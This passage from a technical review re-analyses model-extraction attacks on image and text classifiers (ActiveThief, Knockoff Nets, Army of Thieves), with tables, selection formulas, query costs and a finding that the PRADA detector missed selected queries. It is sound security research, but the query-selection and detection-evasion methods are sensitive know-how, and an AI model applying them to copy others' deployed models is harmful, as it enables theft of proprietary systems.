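| | Combined | −2.23 | +2.21 | +2.09 | −1.10 | +1.54 | +0.50 |
| GTSRB | Random | 67.72% | 77.71% | 79.49% | 82.14% | 83.84% | – |
| | Uncertainty | −0.42 | −3.79 | +0.58 | +1.47 | +1.65 | −0.10 |
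| | K-center | +3.17 | +3.32 | +4.10 | +3.67 | +2.09 | +3.27 |
| | DFAL | +4.99 | +1.73 | +3.94 | +2.27 | +0.14 | +2.61 |
| | Combined | +3.07 | +1.84 | +4.80 | +3.27 | +2.87 | +3.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST (preprint) | Random | 62.36% | 67.61% | 69.32% | 71.76% | 71.57% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +8.82 | +4.58 | +8.07 | +6.12 | +11.06 | +7.73 |
| | K-center | +9.01 | +9.42 | +11.89 | +7.70 | +11.33 | +9.87 |
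| | DFAL | +5.25 | +2.28 | +11.52 | +8.52 | +9.60 | +7.43 |
| | Combined | +11.15 | +13.84 | +13.92 | +9.07 | +11.81 | +11.96 |

In the conference paper's 15 image experiments (three victims at five budgets), the gains over random sampling were modest, averaging 0.4 points for uncertainty sampling, 1.3 for DFAL, and 1.8 for both k-center and the combined rule.

Random sampling never came first, but this is weak evidence against it, because it was being compared with the best of four other methods. If all five were equally good, it would come first only about one time in five. The better evidence is that k-center scored higher than random sampling in 14 of the 15 image experiments, which would happen about once in 2,000 tries if the two methods were equally good and the experiments independent. The experiments are not fully independent, since those at all five budgets use the same victim and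 the same pool, and Pal and colleagues give one figure per setting with no error bars. Still, k-center probably beats random sampling in this set-up, by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on GTSRB.

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling in 6 of the 15 experiments, by as much as 3.8 points. Its small average gain comes almost entirely from MNIST, since its gains and losses on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB nearly cancel out. Pal and colleagues note that Ducoffe and Precioso had also found uncertainty sampling weak on deep networks.

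Pal and colleagues favour the combined rule for images, along with k-center, because it had the highest agreement in 8 of the 15 experiments, against 5 for k-center and 2 for DFAL. However, the combined rule's average gain is no larger than k-center's. It beat k-center on all three victims at 20,000 and 30,000 queries and lost to it on all three at 10,000 and 25,000. The losses at 10,000 may occur because the first shortlist then holds only the 10,000 inputs nearest the boundary of a substitute trained on 1,000 answers, and that boundary is probably a poor guide. The losses at 25,000 are hard to explain.

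In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues reported the combined rule's advantage over random sampling at 20,000 queries as +1.82% on MNIST, +2.92% on CIFAR-10 and +6.04% on GTSRB. These figures are relative to random sampling's agreement, and the gains in percentage points are 1.75, 2.09 and 4.80. The rule also looks better at this budget than at 25,000 queries, where the gains are 0.12, −1.10 and 3.27 points.

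On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, every rule beat random sampling at every budget, usually by more than five points. The combined rule reached 73.51% with 10,000 queries, while random sampling reached only 71.57% with 30,000. Random sampling barely improved after 20,000 queries, although querying the whole pool gave 84.17%. The victim may have assigned few ImageNet photographs to some of the clothing classes, so that random sampling rarely picked images from those classes while the selection rules picked more of them. Pal and colleagues did not publish the class counts needed to test this.

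The conference paper leaves out Fashion-MNIST and QC, the two victims on which selection helped most. Including Fashion-MNIST would raise k-center's average gain on images from 1.8 to 3.8 points. Shukla (2020), a co-author, kept Fashion-MNIST in his master's thesis, *Model Extraction and Active Learning*. He concluded that no single technique suits every dataset and budget, and gave this as his reason for combining DFAL with k-center.

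### Agreement on text classifiers

Without DFAL and the combined rule, the text experiments compare only uncertainty sampling and k-center with random sampling.

| Victim | Rule | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Random | 76.45% | 78.24% | 79.46% | 81.33% | 82.36% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +0.74 | +2.15 | +1.78 | +2.82 | +1.13 | +1.72 |
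| | K-center | +0.67 | +3.00 | +2.50 | +2.62 | +1.60 | +2.08 |
| IMDB | Random | 71.67% | 78.79% | 74.70% | 80.71% | 79.23% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +1.81 | −0.67 | +7.08 | +1.39 | +2.94 | +2.51 |
| | K-center | +6.00 | +0.17 | +5.54 | +0.87 | +3.67 | +3.25 |
| AG News | Random | 74.51% | 80.39% | 82.76% | 83.97% | 84.20% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +0.96 | +1.69 | +0.71 | +0.99 | +2.84 | +1.44 |
| | K-center | +1.36 | −0.76 | +1.45 | +1.00 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
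| QC (preprint) | Random | 53.00% | 58.00% | 57.20% | 64.40% | 60.40% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +5.60 | +7.20 | +7.20 | +1.20 | +8.80 | +6.00 |
| | K-center | +3.80 | +7.60 | +11.40 | +3.00 | +11.40 | +7.44 |

In the conference paper's 15 text experiments, uncertainty sampling improved on random sampling by 1.9 points on average, and k-center by 2.1. Each did worse than random sampling in one experiment. Uncertainty sampling is therefore far more reliable on text than on images.

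The IMDB averages depend on random sampling's dip at 20,000 queries. Without that experiment, the average gains over all the text victims fall to 1.5 and 1.9 points.

### From points of agreement to queries saved

Interpolating between the published figures for random sampling gives an estimate of the queries saved, which Pal and colleagues did not report. On GTSRB, k-center with 15,000 queries saved about a third. On CIFAR-10, k-center reached 72.97% with 20,000 queries. Random sampling would need about 22,000 to match it, so k-center saved 9%.

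The table gives the same estimate for k-center on all eight victims, using the first budget at which random sampling reaches k-center's agreement. Where random sampling did not reach it within 30,000 queries, the saving is a lower bound. The table omits the 30,000-query budget because the experiments include no larger budget for random sampling.

| Victim | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
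| MNIST | 48% | 18% | 8% | over 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | 22% | 9% | −3% |
| GTSRB | 14% | 35% | 32% | over 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 59% | over 50% | over 33% | over 16% |
| MR | 16% | 39% | 29% | over 16% |
| IMDB | 30% | 36% | 19% | over 16% |
| AG News | 10% | −5% | over 33% | over 16% |
| QC | 28% | over 50% | over 33% | over 16% |

Twenty of the 32 entries are estimates rather than bounds, and their median saving is about 20%. The typical saving is probably somewhat higher, because the bounds include most of the results for Fashion-MNIST and QC, where k-center did best.

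Individual entries are not very reliable. On IMDB at 15,000 queries, k-center led random sampling by 0.17 points, which translates to a 36% saving only because random sampling's result dropped at 20,000. The 33% bound for AG News at 20,000 queries depends on a lead of 0.01 points over random sampling's result at 30,000. The MNIST savings fall from 48% to 8% as the query budget doubles, although k-center stayed ahead throughout.

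The largest reduction in queries, more than two-thirds, came from the combined rule on Fashion-MNIST. The 10,000 queries it chose did better than 30,000 random ones.

### What "10–30%" measures

According to the abstract of the conference paper, ActiveThief can extract classifiers "with as few as 10-30% of samples from public datasets". The percentage is a share of the pool. Budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 queries are 8% to 25% of the 120,000 images and 11% to 34% of the 89,000 texts. Random sampling used the same budgets, so the figure does not mean that selection saves 70% to 90% of the queries.

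Pal and colleagues add that with this much data ActiveThief reaches between 61.52% and 98.18% agreement. Random sampling ranges from 63.75% to 97.48% over the same six victims. Its minimum is higher because ActiveThief's 61.52% comes from the combined rule on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, one of the experiments in which selection did worse than random sampling.

The preprint's second headline result compares ActiveThief with querying by uniform noise. With 30,000 queries, ActiveThief's agreement was on average 4.70 times that of 100,000 noise queries on images and 2.11 times on text. Dividing random sampling's agreement by the same noise figures gives 4.47 and 1.94, so nearly all of the improvement comes from using real photographs and text instead of noise. This fits the view of Shafran and colleagues that reported extraction success is mostly an artifact of the data the attacker can use.

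### Is 30% of the pool as good as all of it?

The next table compares 30,000 queries with the full pool. The third column uses the selection rule that did best at 30,000 queries. This slightly favours selection, because an attacker would not know the best rule in advance. The last column shows the share of the gap between random sampling and the full pool that this rule closed.

| Victim | Random, 30,000 | Best rule, 30,000 | Full pool | Share of gap closed |
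|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.54% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.82% | 78.36% | 84.99% | 19% |
| GTSRB | 83.84% | 86.71% | 93.68% | 29% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.57% | 83.38% | 84.17% | 94% |
| MR | 82.36% | 83.96% | 86.21% | 42% |
| IMDB | 79.23% | 82.90% | 86.38% | 51% |
| AG News | 84.20% | 87.04% | 90.07% | 48% |
| QC | 60.40% | 71.80% | 77.80% | 66% |

"Comparable" fairly describes the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it overstates those on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where the selected queries fell 6.6 and 7 points short of the full pool. The GTSRB substitute trained on selected queries disagreed with its victim on 13.3% of test images, compared with 6.3% for the substitute trained on the full pool.

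The size of these gaps depends on which full-pool figures are used. The preprint counts the full image pool as 100,000 photographs instead of 120,000 and reports agreement of 81.57% for CIFAR-10 and 91.42% for GTSRB. By those figures, the selected queries fell short by 3.2 and 4.7 points. The conference paper reports both sets of figures, the higher beside the selection results and the lower in its comparison of architectures. If the extra 20,000 photographs explain the difference, they raised agreement on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, more than twice what the best rule gained over random sampling at 30,000 queries.

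Pal and colleagues advised attackers to make as many queries as possible. At Amazon's 2019 price, querying the whole image pool costs 12 dollars, compared with 3 dollars for 30,000 queries. An attacker who can pay that and isn't stopped by a rate limit can copy the CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign victim better by querying the whole pool than by using any of the selection rules to choose 30,000 images.

### More rounds, and the risk of detection

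More rounds let the substitute guide the choice of queries more often. Pal and colleagues tested the effect at 10,000 queries by raising the number of rounds from 10 to 20, which halved each batch to 350. They used the selection rule that had worked best on each victim.

| Rounds | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Fashion-MNIST (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.80% | 64.20% | 72.71% | 73.51% |
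| 20 | 96.74% | 64.23% | 72.78% | 78.84% |
| Gain (points) | +0.94 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +5.33 |

Doubling the number of rounds nearly doubles the training, but CIFAR-10 and GTSRB gained less than a tenth of a point from it. Fashion-MNIST was again the exception, gaining 5.3 points. In the conference paper, Pal and colleagues wrote that additional rounds improve results with diminishing returns.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether the victim's owner could detect the attack using PRADA. This method measures how far each query lies from the nearest earlier query with the same predicted class, and raises an alarm when those distances stop following a bell curve. It detected the attack of Papernot and colleagues, which generates altered copies of its starting images, after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on GTSRB. It did not detect the combined rule after 30,000 queries, and the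 other rules gave similar results. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the natural photographs in the pool. They did not test a detector designed to notice selected queries.

### The same rules with in-distribution pools

Shukla also tested the selection rules in ordinary active learning, using true labels and a pool of the same kind of data as the victim's. On CIFAR-10, k-center reached 80.80% accuracy with 10,000 labels. By interpolation, random sampling would need about 18,500 labels to match that, so k-center needed 46% fewer. When the pool was ImageNet and the labels were the victim model's outputs, the reduction at 10,000 labels was 4%.

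Selection rules can help more when the query pool is unrelated to the task. On Fashion-MNIST, K-center's average gain was 0.7 points with in-distribution images and 9.9 points with ImageNet. Gains on GTSRB were also larger with ImageNet, at 3.3 points against 1.7.

These comparisons are loose because Shukla used different networks for the two kinds of experiment, measured accuracy in one and agreement in the other, and gave most of the in-distribution runs far fewer labels. Still, the Fashion-MNIST result is consistent with the idea that selection helps most when random queries miss some of the victim's classes. An in-distribution pool contains all the classes in reasonable numbers, so a random sample already covers them.

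### Transferable adversarial examples

An attacker on reconnaissance may care less about agreement than about whether adversarial examples made with the substitute also fool the victim. Pal and colleagues tested this on substitutes built with 10,000 queries. They altered the victim's test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the substitute's error. They used a shift of 0.25, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Transferability is the share of altered images that the victim misclassifies.

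| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 40.28% | 82.61% | 84.83% |
| Random | 49.77% | 85.76% | 93.41% |
| K-center | 47.75% | 85.26% | 93.45% |
| DFAL | 59.55% | 84.25% | 93.83% |
| Combined | 53.08% | 84.30% | 93.34% |

Random sampling had the highest transferability on CIFAR-10 and came within half a point of the best rule on GTSRB. On MNIST it beat k-center by two points but trailed DFAL by almost ten. DFAL may have done well on MNIST because it queries near the decision boundary, which adversarial examples work by crossing. But the same advantage should also have appeared on CIFAR-10, where DFAL came last of the four ActiveThief methods.

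One of the paper's main claims is higher transferability than earlier work. Random sampling is enough to support it, since it beat the attack of Papernot and colleagues on all three victims. That attack had a comparable or larger query budget. In *Supplementary material for ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues list 9,600 queries for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 13,760 for GTSRB, against 10,000 for ActiveThief.

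A later master's thesis, *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning* (Schmidl, 2021), found instead that random sampling had the lowest transferability in 13 of 15 comparisons. Schmidl attacked victims of five architectures on each of the same three datasets, also with 10,000 queries from ImageNet and the same kind of adversarial example. When victim and substitute shared an architecture, DFAL's transferability was about 15 points higher than random sampling's on every dataset.

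Schmidl described his results as in line with those of Pal and colleagues, but his random-sampling results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB clearly are not. His figures may be unreliable, since his agreement table for MNIST gives the same two values for two different victims. The set-ups also differ, because Schmidl used a larger standard network as the substitute and trained his victims for only 20 passes over the data. DFAL was well ahead on MNIST in both sets of experiments. For colour images, the results differ on whether choosing the queries helps an attacker make adversarial examples at all.

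## Learned query policies: Knockoff Nets

ActiveThief applies one selection rule throughout and bases every choice on the substitute's predictions. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) proposed an attack with two variants. The random variant samples images at random, while the adaptive variant learns a policy during the run for which kinds of image to send, using the victim's answers as feedback. In their abstract, they claim better query efficiency for the policy only "in certain settings". These are mainly settings in which the pool contains the victim's own training images.

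### What the policy needs from the pool

Pal and colleagues used ImageNet photographs without their labels. The adaptive policy requires a label on every image in the pool, because it chooses between labels and not between individual images. The labels need no connection to the victim's classes, so an attacker can copy a bird classifier with a pool labelled "teapot", "jaguar" and "goldfinch".

The labels also have to form a hierarchy from coarse groups to fine ones. Orekondy and colleagues built one for their first pool, 1.2 million ImageNet images, by averaging a pretrained network's features over each of the 1,000 categories and clustering the categories into 30 groups. Their second pool, about 550,000 OpenImages photographs, already had a hierarchy.

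Orekondy and colleagues suggest that clustering could supply labels for a pool that has none. But when they attacked a commercial face-analysis service, they used random sampling because they had no relevant labels for their face images. The resulting substitutes reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, for about $30 in queries.

### How the policy chooses and learns

Each node z in the tree has a score $H_t(z)$ at step t. The attacker starts at the root and draws one of its branches with probability

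$$\pi_t(z)=\frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{H_t(z')}},$$

where the sum runs over the branches that share a parent. They repeat the draw at each level until they reach a label, then send the victim four images with that label. Within a label, the choice of images is random.

The victim's answers produce a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how useful the images were. The attacker then adjusts the scores along the path with the gradient bandit algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several options pays best:

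$$H_{t+1}(z_t)=H_t(z_t)+\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r_t)\,(1-\pi_t(z_t)),$$

$$H_{t+1}(z')=H_t(z')-\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r_t)\,\pi_t(z')\quad\text{for } z'\neq z_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is the branch just drawn, $\bar r_t$ is the average reward over the last 25 steps, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn that branch. A reward above the recent average makes the branch more likely and its siblings less likely. The published version of the second line has a plus sign, which is probably a misprint. With two branches, a plus sign would change both scores by the same amount, so the policy would never change.

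For example, suppose a node has three equally likely branches: birds, vehicles and furniture. The attacker draws birds for the first time and gets a reward of 0.9 when the recent average is 0.5. The score for birds rises by 0.27 and the other two scores each fall by 0.13, so the probability of drawing birds rises from 33% to 43%. If this had been the tenth draw of birds, with the same starting probabilities, the probability would have risen only to 34%.

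The attacker also updates the substitute on each group of four answers. After the last query, they retrain it on all the answers for 100 passes. ActiveThief updates its choices about ten times in a run, whereas this policy is updated 15,000 times over 60,000 queries.

### Three ways to reward a query

Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards. All of them use answers that the attacker has already paid for, so they need no extra queries.

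The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities:

$$R_{\text{cert}}=y_{t,(1)}-y_{t,(2)} .$$

This reward is the margin used in uncertainty sampling, but computed from the victim's scores. Orekondy and colleagues prefer large margins rather than small ones because they take the victim's confidence as a sign that an image resembles the victim's training data. The reward requires at least the top two scores, since with only a top-1 label every image would look equally certain.

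On its own, the certainty reward could lead the attacker to query one class over and over. The diversity reward counteracts this by comparing the latest answer with the average of recent answers, $\bar y$:

$$R_{\text{div}}=\sum_k \max(0,\;y_{t,k}-\bar y_k).$$

If recent answers average (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), another answer of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) earns 0.1, while (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) earns 0.7.

The third reward is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the substitute's prediction, which is high when the substitute gets the image wrong. Uncertainty sampling is meant to predict such errors before the query, whereas this reward measures them afterwards and steers later queries towards the same label. This helps only if images with the same label tend to cause similar errors.

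When the attacker uses several rewards, they rescale each to run from 0 to 1, subtract its recent average and add them up.

### Random against adaptive with 60,000 queries

The four victims are all ResNet-34 image classifiers. Caltech256 recognises 256 kinds of everyday object, CUBS200 identifies 200 bird species, Indoor67 sorts photographs of indoor scenes, and Diabetic5 grades retinal scans for damage from diabetes on a five-step scale. Victims and substitutes both started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the victims returned probabilities.

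Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet, OpenImages and a mixed pool of 2.2 million images, which combines those two with the training images of all four victims. The top level of the mixed pool's tree groups images by the dataset they came from. The table gives the substitute's accuracy on the victim's test set and the share of the victim's classes that also appear among the pool's labels. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

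| Victim (its accuracy) | Pool | Shared classes | Random | Adaptive | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (78.8%) | Mixed | 100% | 76.6% | 82.7% | +6.1 |
| | ImageNet | 42% | 75.4% | 76.2% | +0.8 |
| | OpenImages | 44% | 73.6% | 74.2% | +0.6 |
| CUBS200 (76.5%) | Mixed | 100% | 68.3% | 74.7% | +6.4 |
| | ImageNet | 1% | 68.0% | 69.7% | +1.7 |
| | OpenImages | 0.5% | 65.6% | 70.1% | +4.5 |
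| Indoor67 (74.9%) | Mixed | 100% | 68.3% | 76.3% | +8.0 |
| | ImageNet | 15% | 66.5% | 69.9% | +3.4 |
| | OpenImages | 6% | 69.9% | 70.2% | +0.3 |
| Diabetic5 (58.1%) | Mixed | 100% | 48.9% | 48.3% | −0.6 |
| | ImageNet | 0% | 47.7% | 44.6% | −3.1 |
| | OpenImages | 0% | 47.0% | 47.7% | +0.7 |

With the mixed pool, the policy gained six to eight points on three of the four victims. In the eight comparisons that used ImageNet or OpenImages, the gain averaged 1.1 points and exceeded one point only three times.

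Orekondy and colleagues wrote that the policy improved accuracy consistently, by up to 4.5%. The 4.5% is the largest gain with a pool that excludes the victim's training images. On Diabetic5, however, random sampling did better than the policy with two of the three pools.

Several of the smaller differences are probably noise. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.6 points on Diabetic5, which has 1,000 test images, and 1.3 points on Indoor67, which has about 1,300. The paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars.

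The choice of rewards also favours the policy, because Orekondy and colleagues used whichever combination had worked best in each scenario: certainty alone for the mixed pool and all three rewards for the others. An attacker without test data from the victim's task could not compare results to make that choice, and might not know whether the pool contained the victim's training images.

Random sampling left the policy little room for improvement on some victims. With 60,000 random ImageNet photographs, the substitute for the bird classifier reached 68.0% accuracy, although only two ImageNet categories match any of the classifier's 200 species. Querying with the victim's own 6,000 training images gave 70.3%. In a separate test, Orekondy and colleagues showed that substitutes on Caltech256 and Indoor67 averaged over 70% accuracy even on classes with no counterpart in the pool.

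Pretraining probably accounts for part of that success. In another test with random queries, against a CIFAR-10 victim trained from random weights, pretraining the substitute on a different dataset raised its accuracy after 50,000 queries from 46.5% to 78.9%, a much larger gain than any from the adaptive policy.

### How many queries the policy saved

Knockoff Nets plots accuracy against the budget for every victim and pool, but gives figures for only two query savings. On CUBS200 with the mixed pool, random sampling needed 60,000 queries to reach 68.3% accuracy and the policy needed about 10,000, a saving of 83%, which is far more than any in the ActiveThief experiments. On CUBS200 with OpenImages, the policy reached 57% accuracy 1.5 times as fast as random sampling, a saving of 33%. The paper describes this as one of the few pronounced gains with an unrelated pool and calls the others marginal.

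The 83% saving depends on finding a few thousand useful images among 2.2 million. In the first 2,000 steps, or 8,000 queries, the policy concentrated on the bird photographs used to train the victim. It then ran out of them and moved on to labels such as "ostrich" and "jaguar". So by 10,000 queries the attacker had probably sent nearly all of the victim's 6,000 training images, whereas random sampling would have sent about 27.

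Part of the policy's advantage exists before any learning. Orekondy and colleagues set the initial scores so that every label is equally likely, whereas random sampling makes every image equally likely. From the first step, the policy therefore queries a small dataset with many labels far more often than random sampling does. The table gives each victim's training set as a share of the mixed pool, calculated from the dataset sizes.

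| Victim | Share of the pool's images | Share of the pool's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| CUBS200 | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| Indoor67 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Diabetic5 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The policy won only on the three victims that have a larger share of the labels than of the images. On Diabetic5, it started at a disadvantage because the retinal scans have only five of the 2,129 labels.

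But most of the policy's concentration on birds must have come from feedback rather than its starting point, because a policy that never learned would have sent only about 750 of the bird photographs in its first 8,000 queries. An untrained policy would have separated the effects of feedback and the starting point for the other victims, but Orekondy and colleagues did not run one as a control.

### Why it failed on retinal scans

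The Diabetic5 victim gave confident predictions for every image, so the certainty reward could not separate retinal scans from photographs of animals and furniture. The four labels the policy favoured most in the mixed pool were "snail", "fire-hydrant", "porcupine" and "canoe". None of the top 30 was a grade of retinal damage, although the pool held 34,100 of the victim's training scans. Orekondy and colleagues tried other rewards on this victim and found little or no improvement.

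The policy uses the victim's confidence to identify relevant images, and the attacker has no other way to discover when that confidence is uninformative. This is a serious weakness for an attack on a specialised classifier. A medical model with few classes may also be the most expensive kind of victim to build, and so the most attractive to steal.

### Changing the rewards

Orekondy and colleagues compared the rewards on CUBS200 and Caltech256 with budgets of up to 20,000 queries. With the mixed pool, certainty alone worked best. Adding diversity and loss made the results slightly worse, because both encourage the attacker to explore related or untried labels, which is not ideal when the pool already contains the victim's classes. Rewarding uncertainty did poorly, which they attributed to its tendency to select irrelevant images.

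With ImageNet as the pool, every combination of rewards gave little or no improvement over random sampling. The best result came from using all three rewards on CUBS200. Adding the diversity and loss rewards still made the policy spread its queries over more labels. On CUBS200, its top eight ImageNet labels were all birds, but "vine snake" and "jaguar" came next. Even a policy that has learned that the victim classifies birds can gain little if the pool has few images that help to tell one sparrow from another.

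### With and without the tree

Orekondy and colleagues ran the policy on the mixed pool with and without the tree, using all three rewards. Without the tree, the policy had to learn a separate score for each of the 2,129 labels. The version with the tree did better on all four victims, and on CUBS200 the attacker needed half as many queries to reach 50% accuracy.

The likely reason is that there are too few draws to learn about each label separately. With four images per step, 10,000 queries give 2,500 draws, barely more than one per label. In a tree, a good reward for one sparrow also raises the score of the whole bird dataset, so the next draw is more likely to be another bird. The tree is unusually helpful in the mixed pool because its top level separates the victim's training set from everything else. An attacker who downloads a miscellaneous collection of photographs would not have that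 division.

### When the pool holds only part of the victim's data

An attacker might hold some of the victim's training images, or images of only some of its classes. Orekondy and colleagues simulated both by removing images or labels from the mixed pool, keeping 1%, 10%, 50% or all of the overlap with the victim's data. Random sampling did about equally well in every case, which makes sense because it rarely drew those images.

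On Caltech256, the policy lost at most three points of accuracy when only a tenth of the victim's images were kept in the pool. It could find substitutes among the other images, and even with the full mixed pool it often chose pictures of ladders from OpenImages instead of Caltech256.

Missing labels hurt performance more on some victims than on others, and hardly at all on CUBS200. With the certainty reward alone, the attacker kept choosing familiar labels, and adding the diversity and loss rewards restored performance. The best reward therefore depends on how much of the victim's data the pool contains, which the attacker may not know.

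### Later use

Shafran and colleagues called Knockoff Nets one of the strongest extraction attacks. They claimed that access to in-distribution data matters more than the selection policy, and tested this on the original pretrained victim models for Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67, using ImageNet for out-of-distribution queries. The mixed-pool results are partly consistent with that claim, since the policy gained most when the pool contained in-distribution images. Those results also show that a policy can sometimes find these images from the victim's answers alone.

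The adaptive variant is still in use. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) ran it on census data, medical images and text, using the public Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library. Their reward was based on the loss, whereas Orekondy and colleagues used certainty or all three rewards together. The query pool was a fifth of the dataset that supplied the victim's training data, so it was in-distribution. On three census tasks, the substitutes agreed with their victims on more than 91% of inputs.

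Baltz and colleagues studied whether substitutes with similar agreement behave alike in other respects, so their experiments do not test whether the policy saves queries. They also balanced the pool by the victim's predicted classes before extraction. A real attacker would have to query the victim with every image or record in the pool to learn those classes, which would undo any saving.

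## Later selection methods that report larger gains

With ActiveThief, k-center gained about two points over random sampling on average. Three later attacks report much larger gains. *Army of Thieves* reports up to 13 points more agreement than random sampling, and *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) reports up to 27 points more accuracy. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) improved on ActiveThief's rules by up to 11 points. But *Army of Thieves* and *MExMI* change more than the selection rule. Some of their gain comes from training several networks, semi-supervised training on images the attacker never sent to the victim, or a pool that contains the victim's training data. *Marich* changes only the rule, but its gain on a CIFAR-10 victim fell from 15.5 points to 1.2 when the substitute was a stronger, pretrained network.

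### Disagreement among five substitutes

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal and colleagues argue that a single substitute selects poor queries in the early rounds, when it has seen few answers. They train five networks on the same answers and use the whole group, or ensemble, to score the pool. They tested two scores. The consensus score averages the five probability vectors and takes the entropy of the average:

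$$H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p^{(i)}(x).$$

The voting score takes the entropy of the votes, H(v), where $v_k$ is the share of the five networks that predict class k.

The two scores differ when the networks all make the same uncertain prediction. If all five give an image 60% for "dog" and 40% for "fox", the consensus score is 0.67 but the voting score is 0, because every network votes for "dog". If three give 100% for "dog" and two give 100% for "fox", both scores are 0.67.

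The voting score is also coarse because five votes can split in only seven ways, from unanimity to five different answers. In a pool of over a million images, thousands may tie for the top score, and the choice among them is then arbitrary.

The victims are ResNet-34 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUBS-200 (bird species). They return only top-1 labels. The pool is the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million images. The budget is 30,000 queries, with 3,000 reserved for validation and ten batches of 2,700 for training. The five substitutes are AlexNet, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2, all pretrained on ImageNet. Their majority vote is the final prediction.

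After the last query, Jindal and colleagues add semi-supervised training on pool images that have no labels from the victim. They keep images that all five networks classify the same way with at least 90% confidence and whose predictions rarely change when the image is flipped. The networks then train on heavily altered versions of those images, with their shared prediction as the label.

The table shows percentage agreement with the victim. The baselines are single networks, and the last row is the ensemble's ResNet-34 member on its own. Black-Box Dissector is a competing attack from 2022 that relies on erasing parts of images.

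| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| ActiveThief, k-center | 75.71 | 42.77 | 61.19 | 37.68 |
| Black-Box Dissector | 82.14 | 15.37 | 63.61 | 39.07 |
| Black-Box Dissector with k-center | 80.84 | 13.38 | 66.34 | 48.46 |
| Ensemble, consensus | 82.97 | 49.90 | 64.92 | 41.68 |
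| Ensemble, consensus, semi-supervised | 83.62 | 51.76 | 63.03 | 42.19 |
| Ensemble, consensus, k-center | 82.64 | 50.44 | 69.65 | 50.17 |
| Ensemble, voting | 83.82 | 47.95 | 66.10 | 36.46 |
| Ensemble, voting, semi-supervised | 84.12 | 49.85 | 63.78 | 33.58 |
| ResNet-34 member alone (best result) | 75.33 | 44.36 | 61.93 | 39.16 |

In the re-run baselines, entropy did worse than random sampling on all four victims, by 1.6 to 4.9 points. K-center was 1.2 points worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10, tied with it on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, and was 0.8 points better on CUBS-200. On CIFAR-10, random sampling reached almost the same agreement as in the experiments of Pal and colleagues with the same budget (76.88% against 76.82%), but in their experiments k-center beat it by 1.4 points. Each figure appears to come from one run, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The 15% for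 Black-Box Dissector on CIFAR-100 is so far below random sampling that the training probably failed, and beating it is therefore little evidence that a method works well.

The ensemble with consensus selection beat random sampling by 5.4 points on average. But this compares five networks with one, and a majority vote usually beats a single network regardless of the training data. Isolating the effect of selection would require training the same ensemble on 27,000 random queries, which was not done.

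The ensemble's ResNet-34 member is the closest available comparison, because it has the same architecture as the baselines and trains on the queries the ensemble chose. Its agreement was 1.6 points lower than random sampling on CIFAR-10, but higher by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, 0.8 on Caltech-256 and 2.3 on CUBS-200. The average gain is 0.8 points, and the comparison slightly favours selection because the table lists each member's best result. Most of the 5.4-point gain therefore seems to come from combining networks, some of them stronger than ResNet-34, rather than from better queries.

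EfficientNet-B2 alone reached 87.1% agreement on CIFAR-10, three points above the best ensemble, but only 54.8% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the victim, compared with 97.6% for the ensemble's ResNet-34. Jindal and colleagues conclude that networks unlike the victim learn different decision boundaries even when their predictions mostly match. For ActiveThief they quote transfer rates of 57% to 64% from the Black-Box Dissector paper, and they give no figure for random sampling.

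Semi-supervised training added at most 1.9 points of agreement and lowered it in three of eight cases. Jindal and colleagues attribute the drops to class imbalance, because the networks are confident about a few classes and the extra training strengthens those and weakens the others.

K-center gives the best evidence that selection matters in these experiments. With the same five networks, adding it to the consensus score changed little on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised agreement by 4.7 points on Caltech-256 and 8.5 on CUBS-200. Black-Box Dissector showed the same pattern, with gains of 2.7 and 9.4 points. The Caltech-256 and CUBS-200 victims each have at least 200 classes, which leaves only about 100 to 135 queries per class. A rule that spreads queries out may keep rare classes from getting too few.

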